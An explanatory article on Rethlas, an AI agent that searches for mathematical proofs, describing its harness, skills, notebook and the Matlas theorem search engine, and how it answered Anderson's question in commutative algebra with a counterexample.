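# Rethlas, the AI reasoning agent that answered Anderson's question in commutative algebra

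## What Rethlas is and the question it was given

Rethlas is an open-source AI agent that searches for proofs of research-level mathematics and writes them in ordinary mathematical English. Bin Dong, an applied mathematician at Peking University, leads the group that built it with partners at other institutions. The group described Rethlas in an April 2026 preprint, revised on 30 May 2026. The preprint's main result is in commutative algebra, the study of number-like systems in which the order of multiplication does not matter. In 2014, D. D. Anderson, a mathematician at the University of Iowa, asked whether one property of such systems always implies a stronger one. Rethlas constructed an example in which it does not. A second agent, Archon, then rewrote the argument in a form that a computer can check.

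In the summer of 2023, Dong asked a class of students when AI would settle a real mathematical conjecture, according to *北大教授董彬：数学应走出数学，与AI共同进化* (张, 2026), a profile of Dong. Most of them guessed ten or twenty years, and Dong said three. The profile appeared after Rethlas had answered Anderson's question, so the story is weak evidence of foresight, but it does show what the group was aiming for.

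### Model, harness and agent

Rethlas does its reasoning with a base model, a ready-made large language model that the group did not modify. Given some text, such a model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), adds it to the text and predicts again. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, describes it as a function from finite sequences of tokens to probability distributions over a fixed vocabulary, with parameters that training adjusts. Rethlas does not change those parameters, so its users can swap models. The runs that Liu lists used OpenAI's GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

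An agent consists of a model and a harness, which is everything in the agent other than the model. A model by itself only produces text. When that text contains a request in a fixed format, say for a literature search, the harness runs the search and adds the results to the text, and the model continues writing from there. The harness also keeps notes between steps, supplies written instructions and sets the order of work. Liu, who helped to build Rethlas, argues for working on the harness because few research groups can afford to train a model with frontier mathematical ability, whereas a harness is cheap and quick to change.

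Rethlas's harness divides the work between two agents. The generation agent looks for a proof and writes it up like a short paper. The verification agent checks the proof without seeing how the other agent arrived at it, and either accepts it or sends back a list of errors and gaps. They repeat this until the verification agent finds no more problems. Both can search for published theorems with Matlas, the group's search engine. Liu compares the two agents to a mathematician and a referee.

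Rethlas does all of this in English, and its referee is also a language model, so it can in principle accept a flawed proof. Lean 4, a formal language for definitions, statements and proofs, sets a stricter standard because a small program called the kernel mechanically checks that each step follows from the ones before. Writing mathematics in Lean takes far more work than in English because the author must spell out everything a human reader would fill in. Rethlas does not write Lean; Archon wrote the Lean version of the proof about Anderson's question.

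### Rings, ideals and closeness

A ring is a system with addition, subtraction and multiplication, such as the integers or the polynomials in one variable. Every ring here has a 1, and its multiplication is commutative, meaning ab = ba. An ideal is a nonempty subset of a ring that contains the sum of any two of its members and the product of any member with any element of the ring. For example, the multiples of 6 form an ideal in the integers. The notation (a) means the ideal of all multiples of a. If A and B are ideals, A + B is the ideal of all sums of a member of A and a member of B.

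In a Noetherian ring, every ideal has a finite list of generators, elements from which all its other elements can be built. A maximal ideal is an ideal other than the whole ring that is contained in no larger ideal except the whole ring. A Noetherian local ring has exactly one maximal ideal, usually written m. One example is the ring of fractions a/b, where a and b are integers and 5 does not divide b. Its maximal ideal m consists of the fractions whose numerator is a multiple of 5. As in every local ring, each element outside m has an inverse in the ring.

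The maximal ideal also gives a notion of distance. The power mᵏ is the ideal generated by all products of k elements of m, and these powers shrink as k grows. Nagata's *On the Structure of Complete Local Rings* treats them as neighbourhoods of zero, so two elements are close when their difference lies in mᵏ for a large k. In the example, 1 and 626 are close because they differ by 5⁴.

A local ring is complete when every sequence whose terms get arbitrarily close together in this sense has a limit in the ring. Most local rings are not complete, but adding the missing limits always gives a larger ring called the completion. The completion of the ring of fractions above is the ring of 5-adic integers, which contains a square root of −1, although no fraction squares to −1.

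### Anderson's question

Completeness is a demand on sequences of elements. Anderson's question is about two related demands on sequences of ideals. Take a Noetherian local ring R with maximal ideal m, and a decreasing sequence of ideals A₁ ⊇ A₂ ⊇ A₃ ⊇ …. Let I be its intersection, the set of elements that lie in every Aₙ. The ring is quasi-complete if, for every such sequence and every k ≥ 1, there is an index s with

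Aₛ ⊆ I + mᵏ.

The ideals get arbitrarily close to their intersection as the sequence continues. The index s may depend on k and on the sequence.

The ring is weakly quasi-complete if the condition holds for those sequences whose intersection is zero. The formula then becomes

Aₛ ⊆ mᵏ.

So in a weakly quasi-complete ring, if the intersection of a decreasing sequence of ideals is zero, then for each power of m, the ideals are eventually contained in that power. Every quasi-complete ring is weakly quasi-complete, because the second condition is a special case of the first. Anderson asked whether the converse holds. *Open problems in commutative ring theory* (Cahen, Fontana and colleagues, 2013), which appeared in a volume that Springer published in 2014, lists the question as Problem 8a: "Is a weakly quasi-complete ring quasi-complete?"

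The list mixes long-standing conjectures with new questions from current research. Problem 8a is closer to the second kind, since it accompanies a survey chapter by Anderson in the same volume. The condition itself is older. Johnson (1976), in *A note on semilocal rings*, proved it for a class of rings with finitely many maximal ideals, and cites a 1970 note by E. W. Johnson that already has "quasi-complete local rings" in its title. The twelve years without an answer are little evidence of how hard the question was, because a specialised question can stay open that long when few people work on it.

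### What mathematicians knew by 2014

Complete rings are quasi-complete, a result that goes back to a lemma Claude Chevalley published in 1943. The idea of the proof is useful later. Suppose R is complete and that, for some k, no ideal in a certain decreasing sequence is contained in mᵏ. The aim is to find a nonzero element that lies in every ideal in the sequence.

For each j, the ideals Aₙ + mʲ can shrink only finitely many times in a Noetherian local ring, so they eventually equal a fixed ideal Bⱼ. Suppose no Aₙ lies in mᵏ. Then Bₖ has an element bₖ outside mᵏ. Adding a suitable element of mᵏ to bₖ gives an element of Bₖ₊₁, adding a suitable element of mᵏ⁺¹ to that gives an element of Bₖ₊₂, and so on. The corrections lie in higher and higher powers of m, so in a complete ring the corrected elements have a limit b. This limit lies in Aₙ + mʲ for every n and j, and in a Noetherian local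 ring this implies that it lies in every Aₙ. It also lies outside mᵏ, so it is not zero. Therefore, if the intersection of the Aₙ is zero, some Aₙ must lie in mᵏ.

The argument covers sequences with zero intersection. Nagata's *Some Studies on Semilocal Rings* cites Chevalley's lemma in the same form. If a sequence has intersection I, the argument can be applied in the quotient R/I, where elements of R count as equal when they differ by a member of I. This works because a quotient of a complete local ring is complete, and the sequence has zero intersection in R/I.

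Anderson (2014) points out in *Quasi-complete Semilocal Rings and Modules* that the converse of Chevalley's result is false, since every discrete valuation ring is quasi-complete, even if it is not complete. The fractions with no 5 in the denominator form such a ring. Its only ideals are zero, the ring itself and the powers of m. A decreasing sequence of these ideals either stops at one of them, which is then the intersection, or is eventually contained in each power of m. Both cases satisfy the definition of quasi-completeness, but the ring is not complete, since it has no square root of −1. Quasi-completeness is therefore weaker than completeness, and the open question was whether weak quasi-completeness is strictly weaker than quasi-completeness.

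Anderson proved that a ring is quasi-complete exactly when all its quotients are weakly quasi-complete, a result Cahen and colleagues quote next to the problem. This follows almost directly from the definitions. If a sequence in R has intersection I, its image in R/I has intersection zero, and the condition Aₛ ⊆ I + mᵏ in R is the same as the weak condition in R/I. Conversely, every sequence with zero intersection in R/I comes from a sequence in R with intersection I.

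By this test, the answer is no if some weakly quasi-complete ring has a quotient that is not weakly quasi-complete. Such a ring cannot be complete, because every quotient of a complete ring is complete.

A second result of Anderson's ruled out another class of rings, the one-dimensional Noetherian local domains. A domain is a ring in which a product is zero only if one of the factors is. A prime ideal is an ideal, other than the whole ring, that contains a product only when it contains one of the factors. A Noetherian local domain is one-dimensional if it has exactly two prime ideals, zero and m. Cahen and colleagues record that, for these domains, quasi-completeness and weak quasi-completeness both hold exactly when the completion is also a domain. The two properties therefore coincide, so no ring in this class could be a counterexample. Rethlas's counterexample is a two-dimensional domain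 with a one-dimensional quotient that is not quasi-complete.

### A ring that fails the weak condition

The weak condition does not always hold. In one ring of polynomial fractions over the rational numbers, there are ideals that have only zero in common but do not shrink towards zero.

Let R be Q[X,Y] localized at (X,Y). Its elements are the fractions f/g where f and g are polynomials in X and Y with rational coefficients and g has a nonzero constant term. The maximal ideal m consists of the fractions whose numerator has no constant term. More generally, a fraction lies in mᵏ when its numerator has no term of total degree below k.

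Now take the exponential series without its constant term and cut it off:

pₙ(X) = X + X²/2! + … + Xⁿ⁻¹/(n−1)!

with p₁(X) = 0, and set

Aₙ = (Y − pₙ(X)) + mⁿ.

The first ideal is m, the second is (Y − X) + m², and the third is (Y − X − X²/2) + m³.

The sequence decreases. The generator Y − pₙ₊₁(X) of Aₙ₊₁ equals Y − pₙ(X) minus Xⁿ/n!. The first term is in Aₙ by definition, and the second is in mⁿ, which Aₙ contains. Since mⁿ⁺¹ also lies in mⁿ, Aₙ₊₁ lies in Aₙ.

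To show that the intersection is zero, let h be a member of every Aₙ. Multiplying h by its denominator, which has an inverse in R, gives a polynomial that is still in every Aₙ, so we can assume h is a polynomial. Substituting exp(X) − 1 for Y turns the generator Y − pₙ(X) into Xⁿ/n! + Xⁿ⁺¹/(n+1)! + …, which is a multiple of Xⁿ, and also turns members of mⁿ into multiples of Xⁿ. So h(X, exp(X) − 1) is a power series divisible by every power of X, and must be zero. exp(X) is not a root of any nonzero polynomial whose coefficients are polynomials in X, because as X grows along the real line, the term with the highest power of exp(X) outgrows the sum of the others. Therefore h is zero.

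But none of the ideals is contained in m². The first ideal is m itself, and for n ≥ 2 each Aₙ contains Y − pₙ(X), which lies outside m² because its linear terms are Y − X. So no index s satisfies the condition for k = 2, and R is not weakly quasi-complete.

Chevalley's argument fails in R because the elements Y − pₙ(X) converge to Y − exp(X) + 1, which is not in R. This limit exists only in the completion of R, the ring of formal power series in X and Y. The corresponding ideals in the completion all contain it, so their intersection there is not zero.

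Under the criterion Anderson drew from this picture, a Noetherian local domain is weakly quasi-complete exactly when every nonzero prime ideal of its completion contains a nonzero element of the domain. The multiples of Y − exp(X) + 1 form a nonzero prime ideal of the completion, and the substitution above shows that zero is the only element of R in this ideal.

### A question, not a conjecture

There is some confusion about names, partly because Anderson did publish a conjecture about the same polynomial rings. That conjecture belongs to Problem 8b, the companion of 8a. It states that the ring of polynomials in two or more variables over any field k, localized in the same way, is never weakly quasi-complete. Anderson proved it for countable fields, which include the rational numbers. Farley proved the remaining cases in a three-page note, *Quasi-Completeness and Localizations of Polynomial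 Domains*.

The note starts with the smallest subfield K of k, which is countable, and a power series f over K that has no nonzero polynomial multiple over K. Suppose some multiple fg over k were a nonzero polynomial. Expanding the coefficients of g in a basis of k over K splits g into components over K, and the product of f with at least one of them would be a nonzero polynomial over K, which contradicts the choice of f. A standard decomposition of ideals then gives the prime ideal that the criterion requires. The conjecture is therefore true, and Farley (2016) settled it a decade before Rethlas existed.

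Problem 8a, by contrast, is worded as a yes-or-no question and does not commit Anderson to either answer. The answer is no: weak quasi-completeness does not imply quasi-completeness. Members of the team have used different names for the problem. Liu calls it "Anderson's question". *On Some Open Problems in Commutative Algebra Resolved by Rethlas* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) labels it "Anderson's conjecture" and rewords it as a task: "Prove that there exists a weakly quasi-complete ring that is not quasi-complete." The paper's introduction, however, says that Anderson asked whether the two properties coincide, and reports a negative answer.

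Peking University's *Chinese AI cracks decade-old maths problem without human input* (2026), a reprint of an article from the *Independent*, says the system solved an "algebra conjecture" but doesn't mention that the answer is negative. A reader would naturally conclude that Anderson, who died in 2022, had proposed a theorem and that the machine had proved it. The article also says the solution took 80 hours of running time, but that was the time for Archon's work in Lean. Rethlas found its proof in about 45 minutes.

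The rewording by Jiang and colleagues would matter more if it had been the instruction to Rethlas, because telling the agent to prove that a counterexample exists would reveal that the implication does not always hold. Dong's group reports that it asked Rethlas to explore both possibilities, a proof that the implication always holds and a ring in which it fails, so deciding which was correct was part of the task.

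## How the generation agent searches for a proof

Rethlas starts from a text file that states the problem. Liu advises users to write "prove or disprove" if the statement may be false, as the group in effect did with Anderson's question. Users can also put relevant papers in a folder next to the problem file, preferably as plain text or LaTeX (the typesetting language mathematicians use) rather than PDF.

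*Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification*, the April preprint by Ju, Gao and colleagues (2026), describes how the generation agent works. The agent runs on Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, which can already execute commands and read and write files on the user's computer. Rethlas adds its own instructions, a notebook, and tools for searching theorems and submitting proofs. In the Anderson run, Codex used GPT-5.4.

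The agent's general instructions are in a file called AGENTS.md. *Natural-Language Proof Systems*, a set of course notes from Xiamen University Malaysia, describes this file and the rest of the public code as of about May 2026. The agent must stay inside its working directory. It reads the problem, then any papers the user supplied, and only then searches elsewhere. It must record every intermediate result, and it may call the verification agent only once it has a full proof.

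### Skills without a fixed order

For the mathematics, the agent relies on skills. A skill is an instruction file for one habit of work, such as constructing counterexamples. Liu prints part of the skill for toy examples, which is very short. The agent should construct simpler cases, such as ones of low degree or small dimension, make sure that they satisfy all the assumptions of the target statement, and check that the conclusion also holds. A graduate student would find this obvious, but the file prompts the model to do something it might otherwise skip, without adding any mathematics that the model lacks.

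The agent loads a skill when it judges that skill relevant. This saves space in the context, the text available to the model at each step. *Learning by Doing* (2026) describes a common format for skills in which an agent first sees a short description of each one and then reads the full text of those it selects. The paper also cautions that opening a skill doesn't prove the agent followed it, which applies to Rethlas's logs too.

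Ju and colleagues let the agent choose the order in which it uses its skills. It assesses the state of the problem, chooses a skill, applies it and then assesses the state again. A fixed order would be easier to predict, but it would make the agent construct toy examples even when it only needs a theorem from the literature.

The following statement, invented for the purpose, is small enough to show what the main skills do:

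n² + n + 41 is prime for every n from 0 on.

Suppose the agent has to prove or disprove this statement and does not see how to begin. When its reasoning stalls, it uses the toy-example skill. The examples should satisfy both the assumptions and the conclusion, so that the agent can see how the assumptions take effect and look for patterns. Here n = 0, 1 and 2 give 41, 43 and 47, and the values stay prime up to n = 39, which gives 1601. The skill outputs these examples and any pattern the agent notices in them. Forty primes in a row look like good evidence that the statement is true.

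Once it has learned enough from examples, searches and earlier attempts, the agent proposes plans. Each plan splits the goal into subgoals that together would imply it. One plan for the invented statement has two subgoals:

1. No prime below 41 divides any number of the form n² + n + 41.
2. Every composite number of this form has a prime factor below 41.

If both were true, no value could be composite.

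Once the agent has one or more plans, it turns to direct proving, in which it tries to prove each plan's subgoals and notes the key obstacle where it fails. The first subgoal follows from the toy examples. Whether a prime p divides n² + n + 41 depends only on the remainder of n after division by p, so checking n = 0, 1, …, p − 1 is enough. For p below 41, the values at these n are among the forty primes on the list. These primes are all at least 41, so p divides none of them.

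The second subgoal is harder. A composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so the subgoal holds as long as the value is below 41² = 1681, which covers every n up to 39. The argument does not work for larger n, and the agent records this obstacle.

A claim that now rests on half an argument is a case for the counterexample skill, which the agent uses when a conjecture or an intermediate claim looks fragile. It searches for a case in which the assumptions hold and the conclusion fails, and tries standard obstructions and known pathological constructions. The recorded obstacle suggests n = 40, and

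40² + 40 + 41 = 1681 = 41².

The statement is false. The agent could also have found this by rewriting n² + n + 41 as n(n + 1) + 41, which is a multiple of 41 whenever 41 divides n or n + 1. The first such n after 0 is 40. A run that began with the counterexample skill might have finished in one step, without any examples or plans. In longer problems, the same skill lets the agent discard a false lemma before building on it.

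### Searching for results

The agent searches the literature when it needs a theorem, a construction, an example or background knowledge. It first queries Matlas, which ranks published statements by how close they are in meaning to the query. It may then use ordinary web search to look up terminology or follow up references in the results.

Before using a matching statement, the agent has to expand the definitions in the source, check that the theorem applies to the problem, and watch for terms that two papers use differently. Ju and colleagues also instruct it to read the proof as well as the statement, since a construction or reduction may carry over to a problem that the theorem does not cover. The agent therefore ends up with statements, their sources, and techniques that might be worth trying.

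By a standard theorem, no nonconstant polynomial with integer coefficients takes only prime values at n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. An agent that found this theorem through a search could disprove the invented statement without computing the polynomial's value at n = 40.

### When every plan fails

The first few plans for a research problem usually fail. If the agent has tried all of them by direct proving and none fully succeeds, it moves to recursive proving. It launches several subagents, each with its own context, to work in parallel. Each subagent receives one plan, the key difficulties that arose in it, and the difficulties from the other plans. It then works on that plan the way the main agent works on the whole problem.

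The difficulties from the other plans matter because different plans often rely on the same step. If one plan failed because a lemma was false, a subagent with another plan should not spend an hour trying to prove that lemma. Ju and colleagues let a subagent refine, extend or locally revise its plan, but tell it not to discard the plan. Without this restriction, several subagents could abandon their plans for the same new idea and lose their partial work.

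If the subagents also fail, the agent uses the skill for identifying key failures. It compares the failed attempts and looks for what they have in common, such as a recurring obstruction, a way of splitting the problem that never helps, or missing background knowledge. The resulting summary guides the next set of plans. For example, if three different plans for the invented statement had all broken down once the values reached 41², that would be a reason to suspect the statement itself rather than any one plan. In the Anderson run, the agent drafted three plans and then settled on a fourth.

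*Danus* (Liu, Gao et al., 2026), a paper on a successor system, nevertheless describes Rethlas as pursuing one line of reasoning at a time. This is easily reconciled with the use of parallel subagents, since they explore in parallel but everything that survives goes into a single proof document, which two agents cannot safely edit at once.

### The notebook

A run produces far more text than the final proof contains, and the agent keeps the useful part in notes on disk. According to *Natural-Language Proof Systems*, the code sorts these notes into ten categories, called channels. Four hold reasoning: immediate conclusions, subgoals, proof steps and major decisions. The other six hold toy examples, counterexamples, failed paths, reports from the verification agent, the state of each branch of the search, and a log of events.

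The notes are append-only, so the agent can add entries but cannot change or delete old ones. A failed attempt therefore stays on record even if the agent later becomes convinced that the approach was promising. Liu says the main benefit is avoiding repeated mistakes, which waste computing time.

To find something in its notes, the agent sends a query, which it can restrict to certain channels. The notes come back in an order determined by BM25, a standard formula for keyword search. BM25 gives each note a score by adding up one term for every word in the query. In its usual form, the term for a word is

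w · f(k + 1) / (f + k(1 − b + bL/M)).

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the note, L is the length of the note and M is the average length of all notes. The constants k and b are often set to about 1.2 and 0.75. The weight w measures how rare the word is. If there are N notes and d of them contain the word, a common choice is

w = ln(1 + (N − d + 0.5)/(d + 0.5)).

Suppose the notebook for the invented statement has ten notes, nine containing "prime" and one containing "square". The weight of "prime" is only about 0.15, because the word hardly distinguishes one note from another, while the weight of "square" is about 1.99. The note about 41² therefore ranks first for the query "prime square".

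The rest of the formula adjusts for repetition and length. In a note of average length, a word that occurs once contributes its weight w. A second occurrence raises this to about 1.4w, and further repetitions can never raise it above 2.2w, so a note cannot rank first just by repeating one word. In a note of twice the average length, one occurrence contributes only about 0.7w, because a longer note is more likely to contain any given word by chance.

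BM25 compares words, not meanings, so if the note describes 1681 as "41 times 41", the query "square" will miss it. The agent can search again with different words, as the agents in *BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026) were told to do when the first five results from a collection of company documents were not sufficient. The problem is probably smaller in a notebook than in the mathematical literature, because the same model writes both the notes and the queries. *Learning by Doing* also uses keyword search for its skill descriptions, based on the untested expectation that comparing meanings would not work better on short texts with explicit names.

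### The blueprint

When the agent judges its argument complete, it writes the blueprint, a text file of lemmas, each with a statement and a proof. The file ends with the main theorem in the exact words of the problem file, which makes it harder for the agent to prove an easier variant and present it as the solution. If the proof uses a published result, the agent has to quote the full statement and give the source.

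The blueprint for the invented statement could be a few lines long. A lemma would state that 40² + 40 + 41 = 41², and the main theorem would repeat the original claim and conclude that it is false. The forty primes and the failed plan would stay in the notebook because the disproof does not need them.

The generation agent then submits the statement and the proof to the verification agent. If the verification agent rejects them, it gives hints for repair, and the generation agent edits the same file and resubmits it. The file is called blueprint.md until the verification agent accepts it, and blueprint_verified.md afterwards.

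### From one round to the next

Each submission closes a round. The verification agent starts every round with an empty context, while the generation agent keeps its context, including its partial progress, its dead ends and what Liu calls its intuition. This history helps the generation agent with repairs. For example, if a verification report identifies a problem with a lemma that the agent chose because two simpler versions had failed, the agent can repair the lemma instead of going back to one of those versions. The notebook preserves only the parts of this history that the agent chose to record, and the agent has to look them up to use them.

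A long memory can also do harm. Ju and colleagues observed that in long sessions of Archon, the agent that writes Lean, a context full of failed attempts and pessimistic comments was associated with less persistence on difficult lemmas. They responded by adding a second agent to Archon, which plans the work from a fresh context. They did not do the same for Rethlas, perhaps because Archon worked far longer on Anderson's question than Rethlas did. The case for an unbroken context is weaker when Rethlas runs for several hours.

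Liu reports that Rethlas also blocks literature searches in odd rounds and allows them in even ones, to balance independent thinking with learning from existing work. An agent that can always search may keep adapting known theorems when a problem needs a new idea, but without searching it will miss results it could not plausibly rediscover, including one on which the Anderson counterexample depends.

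The rule is probably newer than that counterexample. Ju and colleagues do not mention it in their description of the generation agent, and the Anderson run began with a broad literature search, which the current rule would have blocked if rounds are counted from one. Liu presents the rule as a design principle but does not compare runs with and without it, so it is unclear whether it helps.

### The paper, the code and the settings

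Apart from the search rule, the design has changed little since April. Ju and colleagues list seven skills: toy examples, counterexamples, searching for results, proposing plans, direct proving, recursive proving and identifying key failures. Liu's list of November 2026 keeps these seven and adds three: drawing immediate conclusions, querying the notes and verifying the proof. However, the agent in the April paper already had instructions to consult its memory, and the code of about May already had a channel for immediate conclusions and a tool for calling the verification agent. The workers in Danus also use Rethlas's skills essentially unchanged.

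The models have changed much faster. Ju and colleagues used GPT-5.4 for both agents unless they stated otherwise. For a later problem on algebraic groups, they used GPT-5.5 for the generation agent and kept GPT-5.4 for the verification agent. Rethlas then found a counterexample in combinatorics with GPT-5.6 Sol and proved a conjecture in number theory with GPT-6 Astra. Liu expects stronger models to make some step-by-step skills unnecessary. The published comparisons do not show whether this has already happened, because they compare the complete Rethlas system with a model working without it and do not test the effect of removing individual skills.

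Users set the model and the reasoning effort separately. Reasoning effort controls how long the model thinks at each step, and its higher levels are high, xhigh and max. The algebraic-groups run used xhigh for both agents, and the combinatorics run used max for the generation agent. Liu's sample instructions for new users also use max for the generation agent, with xhigh for the verification agent and GPT-5.6 Sol for both. A typical run takes one to five hours.

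A desktop version, Rethlas-OSV, uses a stricter verification agent and can run several branches of the search in parallel. For a first attempt, Liu suggests one to three branches and 20 rounds, after which the user can resume the run with more.

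## Matlas, the search engine for theorems

Matlas returns individual definitions, theorems, corollaries, examples and remarks. An ordinary web search returns whole pages or papers, which the agent then has to read to see whether they contain what it needs. The difference matters most for results that a paper proves on the way to its main theorem. The title and abstract may not mention a lemma that the agent needs, but Matlas can return that lemma as easily as the main theorem because it indexes each statement separately.

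### How a query works

The agent queries Matlas with a mathematical statement worded like the theorem it is looking for. A neural network called an embedding model converts the query into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The model is trained to give texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. Matlas already stores such a vector for every statement in its index, and it returns the statements whose vectors are closest to the query's.

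The measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For a query q and a stored statement v with d coordinates each, it is

cos(q, v) = (q₁v₁ + q₂v₂ + … + q_d v_d) / (|q| |v|),

where |q| and |v| are the lengths of the vectors. The value is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

Two coordinates are enough for an example. Suppose the query is (0.6, 0.8) and the index holds two statements, one at (0.8, 0.6) and one at (1, 0). All three vectors have length 1, so the denominator is 1 and the similarities are

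0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96

and

0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6.

Matlas would list the statement at (0.8, 0.6) first. Its similarity to the query is 0.96 and would stay the same if its vector were twice as long, because similarity depends only on direction.

The public version of Matlas uses the open embedding model Qwen3-Embedding-8B, according to the engine's technical paper, *Matlas* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The model produces vectors with 4,096 coordinates. Before embedding a query, Matlas adds an instruction that describes the task as finding theorems. The instruction probably helps. In *Semantic Search over 9 Million Mathematical Theorems*, Alexander, Leonen and colleagues (2026) tested a similar one on TheoremSearch, an engine they built at the University of Washington with the same embedding model. With the instruction, the share of queries with the right theorem among the first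 ten results rose from 55.3% to 64.5%.

Comparing one query with every vector in an index of this size would take about 35 billion multiplications. TheoremSearch avoids most of them with a rough first pass that reduces each coordinate to a single bit. If the bit records whether a coordinate is positive, the query in the example and the statement at (0.8, 0.6) both become 11, while the statement at (1, 0) becomes 10. TheoremSearch then selects a few hundred candidates whose bits differ least from the query's and computes the cosine similarity only for those. A search takes about three seconds. Matlas keeps its vectors in a vector database, a type of software that usually relies on such shortcuts.

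A keyword search like the one in Rethlas's notebook would work less well on the literature, because two authors may describe the same property in different terms.

### The version that Rethlas used

When Rethlas answered Anderson's question, it used an internal test version of Matlas on a page of leansearch.net. The index held about 13.6 million statements that the group had extracted from the preprint server arXiv without further processing. Ju and colleagues explain this in a footnote to the Rethlas paper and say they intend to retire the test system.

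The public version, matlas.ai, searches a different collection, with 8.51 million statements from 435,000 published papers in 180 journals and more than 1,900 textbooks. The Matlas paper gives 8.07 million for what appears to be the same set of papers and books. Liu still gave the larger figure in November 2026, so the group probably extracted more statements after writing the paper.

Ju and colleagues chose the journals by counting citations in the proceedings of the International Congress of Mathematicians, the field's main general conference. A journal qualified if the proceedings cited its papers from 2007 to 2021 more than 50 times and it had published at least 100 papers in that period. The group obtained 606,000 papers from these journals, of which 435,000 contained mathematical statements. It also listed 3,300 textbooks from five publishers and was able to collect 1,900 of them.

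The reason for the change is that a published theorem is a safer basis for a proof than one from an arbitrary preprint, though peer review doesn't guarantee that a theorem is true. The journals also go back to 1826, whereas arXiv began in 1991. But matlas.ai omits preprints that no journal has published yet, and the solution to an open problem may depend on one. It also omits specialised journals that the congress rarely cites.

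In the Anderson run, a query about weakly quasi-complete rings led Rethlas towards the line of research in which it later found Jensen's theorem. This is evidence that searching by meaning can help solve a research problem. Because the run used the arXiv version of Matlas, it does not show that peer-reviewed sources or the processing in matlas.ai improve the search.

### Statements that depend on earlier definitions

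The processing deals with a common obstacle, which is that many theorems make no sense outside their paper. Suppose a paper contains these three statements, in which "snug" is an invented word:

1. Definition. A Noetherian local domain is snug if every nonzero prime ideal of its completion contains a nonzero element of the domain.
2. Theorem. Every snug ring is weakly quasi-complete.
3. Corollary. If a ring as in the theorem is one-dimensional, its completion is a domain.

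The theorem is one half of Anderson's criterion, but that line alone doesn't give a reader or an embedding model enough information to determine what the theorem asserts. A query about prime ideals in the completion would probably miss it, because its text mentions neither prime ideals nor completions.

Matlas solves this by unfolding, which means writing the necessary definitions and assumptions into the statement. The theorem becomes "Let R be a Noetherian local domain such that every nonzero prime ideal of its completion contains a nonzero element of R. Then R is weakly quasi-complete."

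To do this for hundreds of thousands of documents, Matlas first has to find the statements. The group converts PDFs to text by optical character recognition. A language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, then reads the text and writes search patterns that locate the start of each candidate statement. It writes separate patterns for each document, since one author may write "Theorem 2.3" and another "2.3 Theorem". The model then processes the candidates in overlapping batches of five, with a default window of 4,000 characters for each candidate, and records each statement's type, its wording and the other statements it depends on.

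These dependencies form a graph with an arrow from A to B whenever B depends on A. Statements that depend on nothing else make up layer 0. Removing them leaves a new set of statements without incoming arrows, which make up layer 1, and so on. Matlas unfolds the layers in order. In the example, the definition is in layer 0, the theorem in layer 1 and the corollary in layer 2. When Matlas reaches the corollary, it can use the unfolded theorem and doesn't have to trace "snug" back to the definition.

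Ju and colleagues contrast this with giving a language model everything that precedes a statement and having it pick out all the relevant definitions at once. Working by layers keeps each step small, but it lets mistakes spread. If the model misreads the definition of "snug", the error carries over to both the theorem and the corollary. The dependency links are also local, so the model may overlook an assumption that the author stated once, many pages earlier.

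### Measurements

The Matlas paper reports no retrieval test, either on queries with known answers or against another search engine, and nobody seems to have published such a comparison since. The closest alternative to Matlas is TheoremSearch, which has 9.2 million statements, almost all from arXiv.

Alexander and colleagues tested it on 111 queries with the help of three research mathematicians, who described theorems from memory without looking at the index. Most of the queries concern algebraic geometry, analysis and partial differential equations. The table gives the share of queries for which each tool listed the right answer among its first 1, 10 or 20 results. Google and arXiv's own search cannot return single theorems, so for them the right answer is the paper containing the theorem.

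| Tool | Target | First result | First 10 | First 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TheoremSearch | theorem | 17.1% | 38.7% | 45.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | theorem | 17.1% | 25.2% | 27.0% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 with search | theorem | 11.7% | 18.0% | 19.8% |
| TheoremSearch | paper | 24.3% | 50.5% | 56.8% |
| Google Search | paper | 16.2% | 37.8% | 37.8% |
| arXiv search | paper | 0.9% | 1.8% | 2.7% |

TheoremSearch was no better than Gemini at putting the right theorem first. It did better when results further down the list also counted, which suits an agent like Rethlas that can quickly read twenty statements and discard the irrelevant ones. Even so, the right theorem was missing from the first twenty results for more than half of the queries. The two chatbots are also about a year old, and current ones may well do better.

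TheoremSearch embeds short plain-English descriptions of theorems, written by a language model, rather than the theorems themselves. In the same paper's test with a small embedding model, this raised the share of theorems found in the first twenty results from 9.0% with raw LaTeX to 25.2%. Matlas embeds the unfolded statements themselves, so it might benefit from descriptions too, though a larger embedding model may handle formulas better.

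The other finding is that search improved when the language model saw the paper's first section as well as the theorem it was describing. On a smaller algebraic geometry collection, the right answer was in the first ten results for 73.7% of queries, compared with 65.8% when the model saw the theorem alone. With the abstract instead of the first section, the figure was 64.5%. This fits the idea behind unfolding, since a first section often contains the definitions and an abstract rarely does. But the evidence is thin, because a handful of queries account for the difference.

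Better search does not necessarily lead to better proofs, but Alexander and colleagues describe one question about families of elliptic surfaces that Claude Opus 4.5 answered incorrectly on its own and correctly with access to TheoremSearch. No published comparison shows how Rethlas would do with web search alone.

### Where the search goes wrong

Two statements can have a high similarity but different meanings. For example, "every quasi-complete ring is weakly quasi-complete" is true by definition, while Rethlas refuted the converse, "every weakly quasi-complete ring is quasi-complete." An embedding model is likely to place these sentences close together because they use the same words.

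Kurgan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TheoremGraph*, measured how often statements with similar embeddings express different results. They took statements from Lean projects, found the nearest arXiv statement to each and asked GPT-5.4 whether the two expressed the same result, counting generalisations and special cases as matches. They used the same embedding model as Matlas, but applied it to short descriptions of the statements. Only 48% of pairs with a similarity of at least 0.8 matched, compared with 87% of those above 0.9. In smaller samples, 23% matched between 0.7 and 0.8, and 2% between 0.6 and 0.7. By these results, the similarity of 0.96 in the worked example would be good evidence of a match, and a similarity of 0.6 would be very weak evidence. The percentages may differ for Matlas, which compares other kinds of text.

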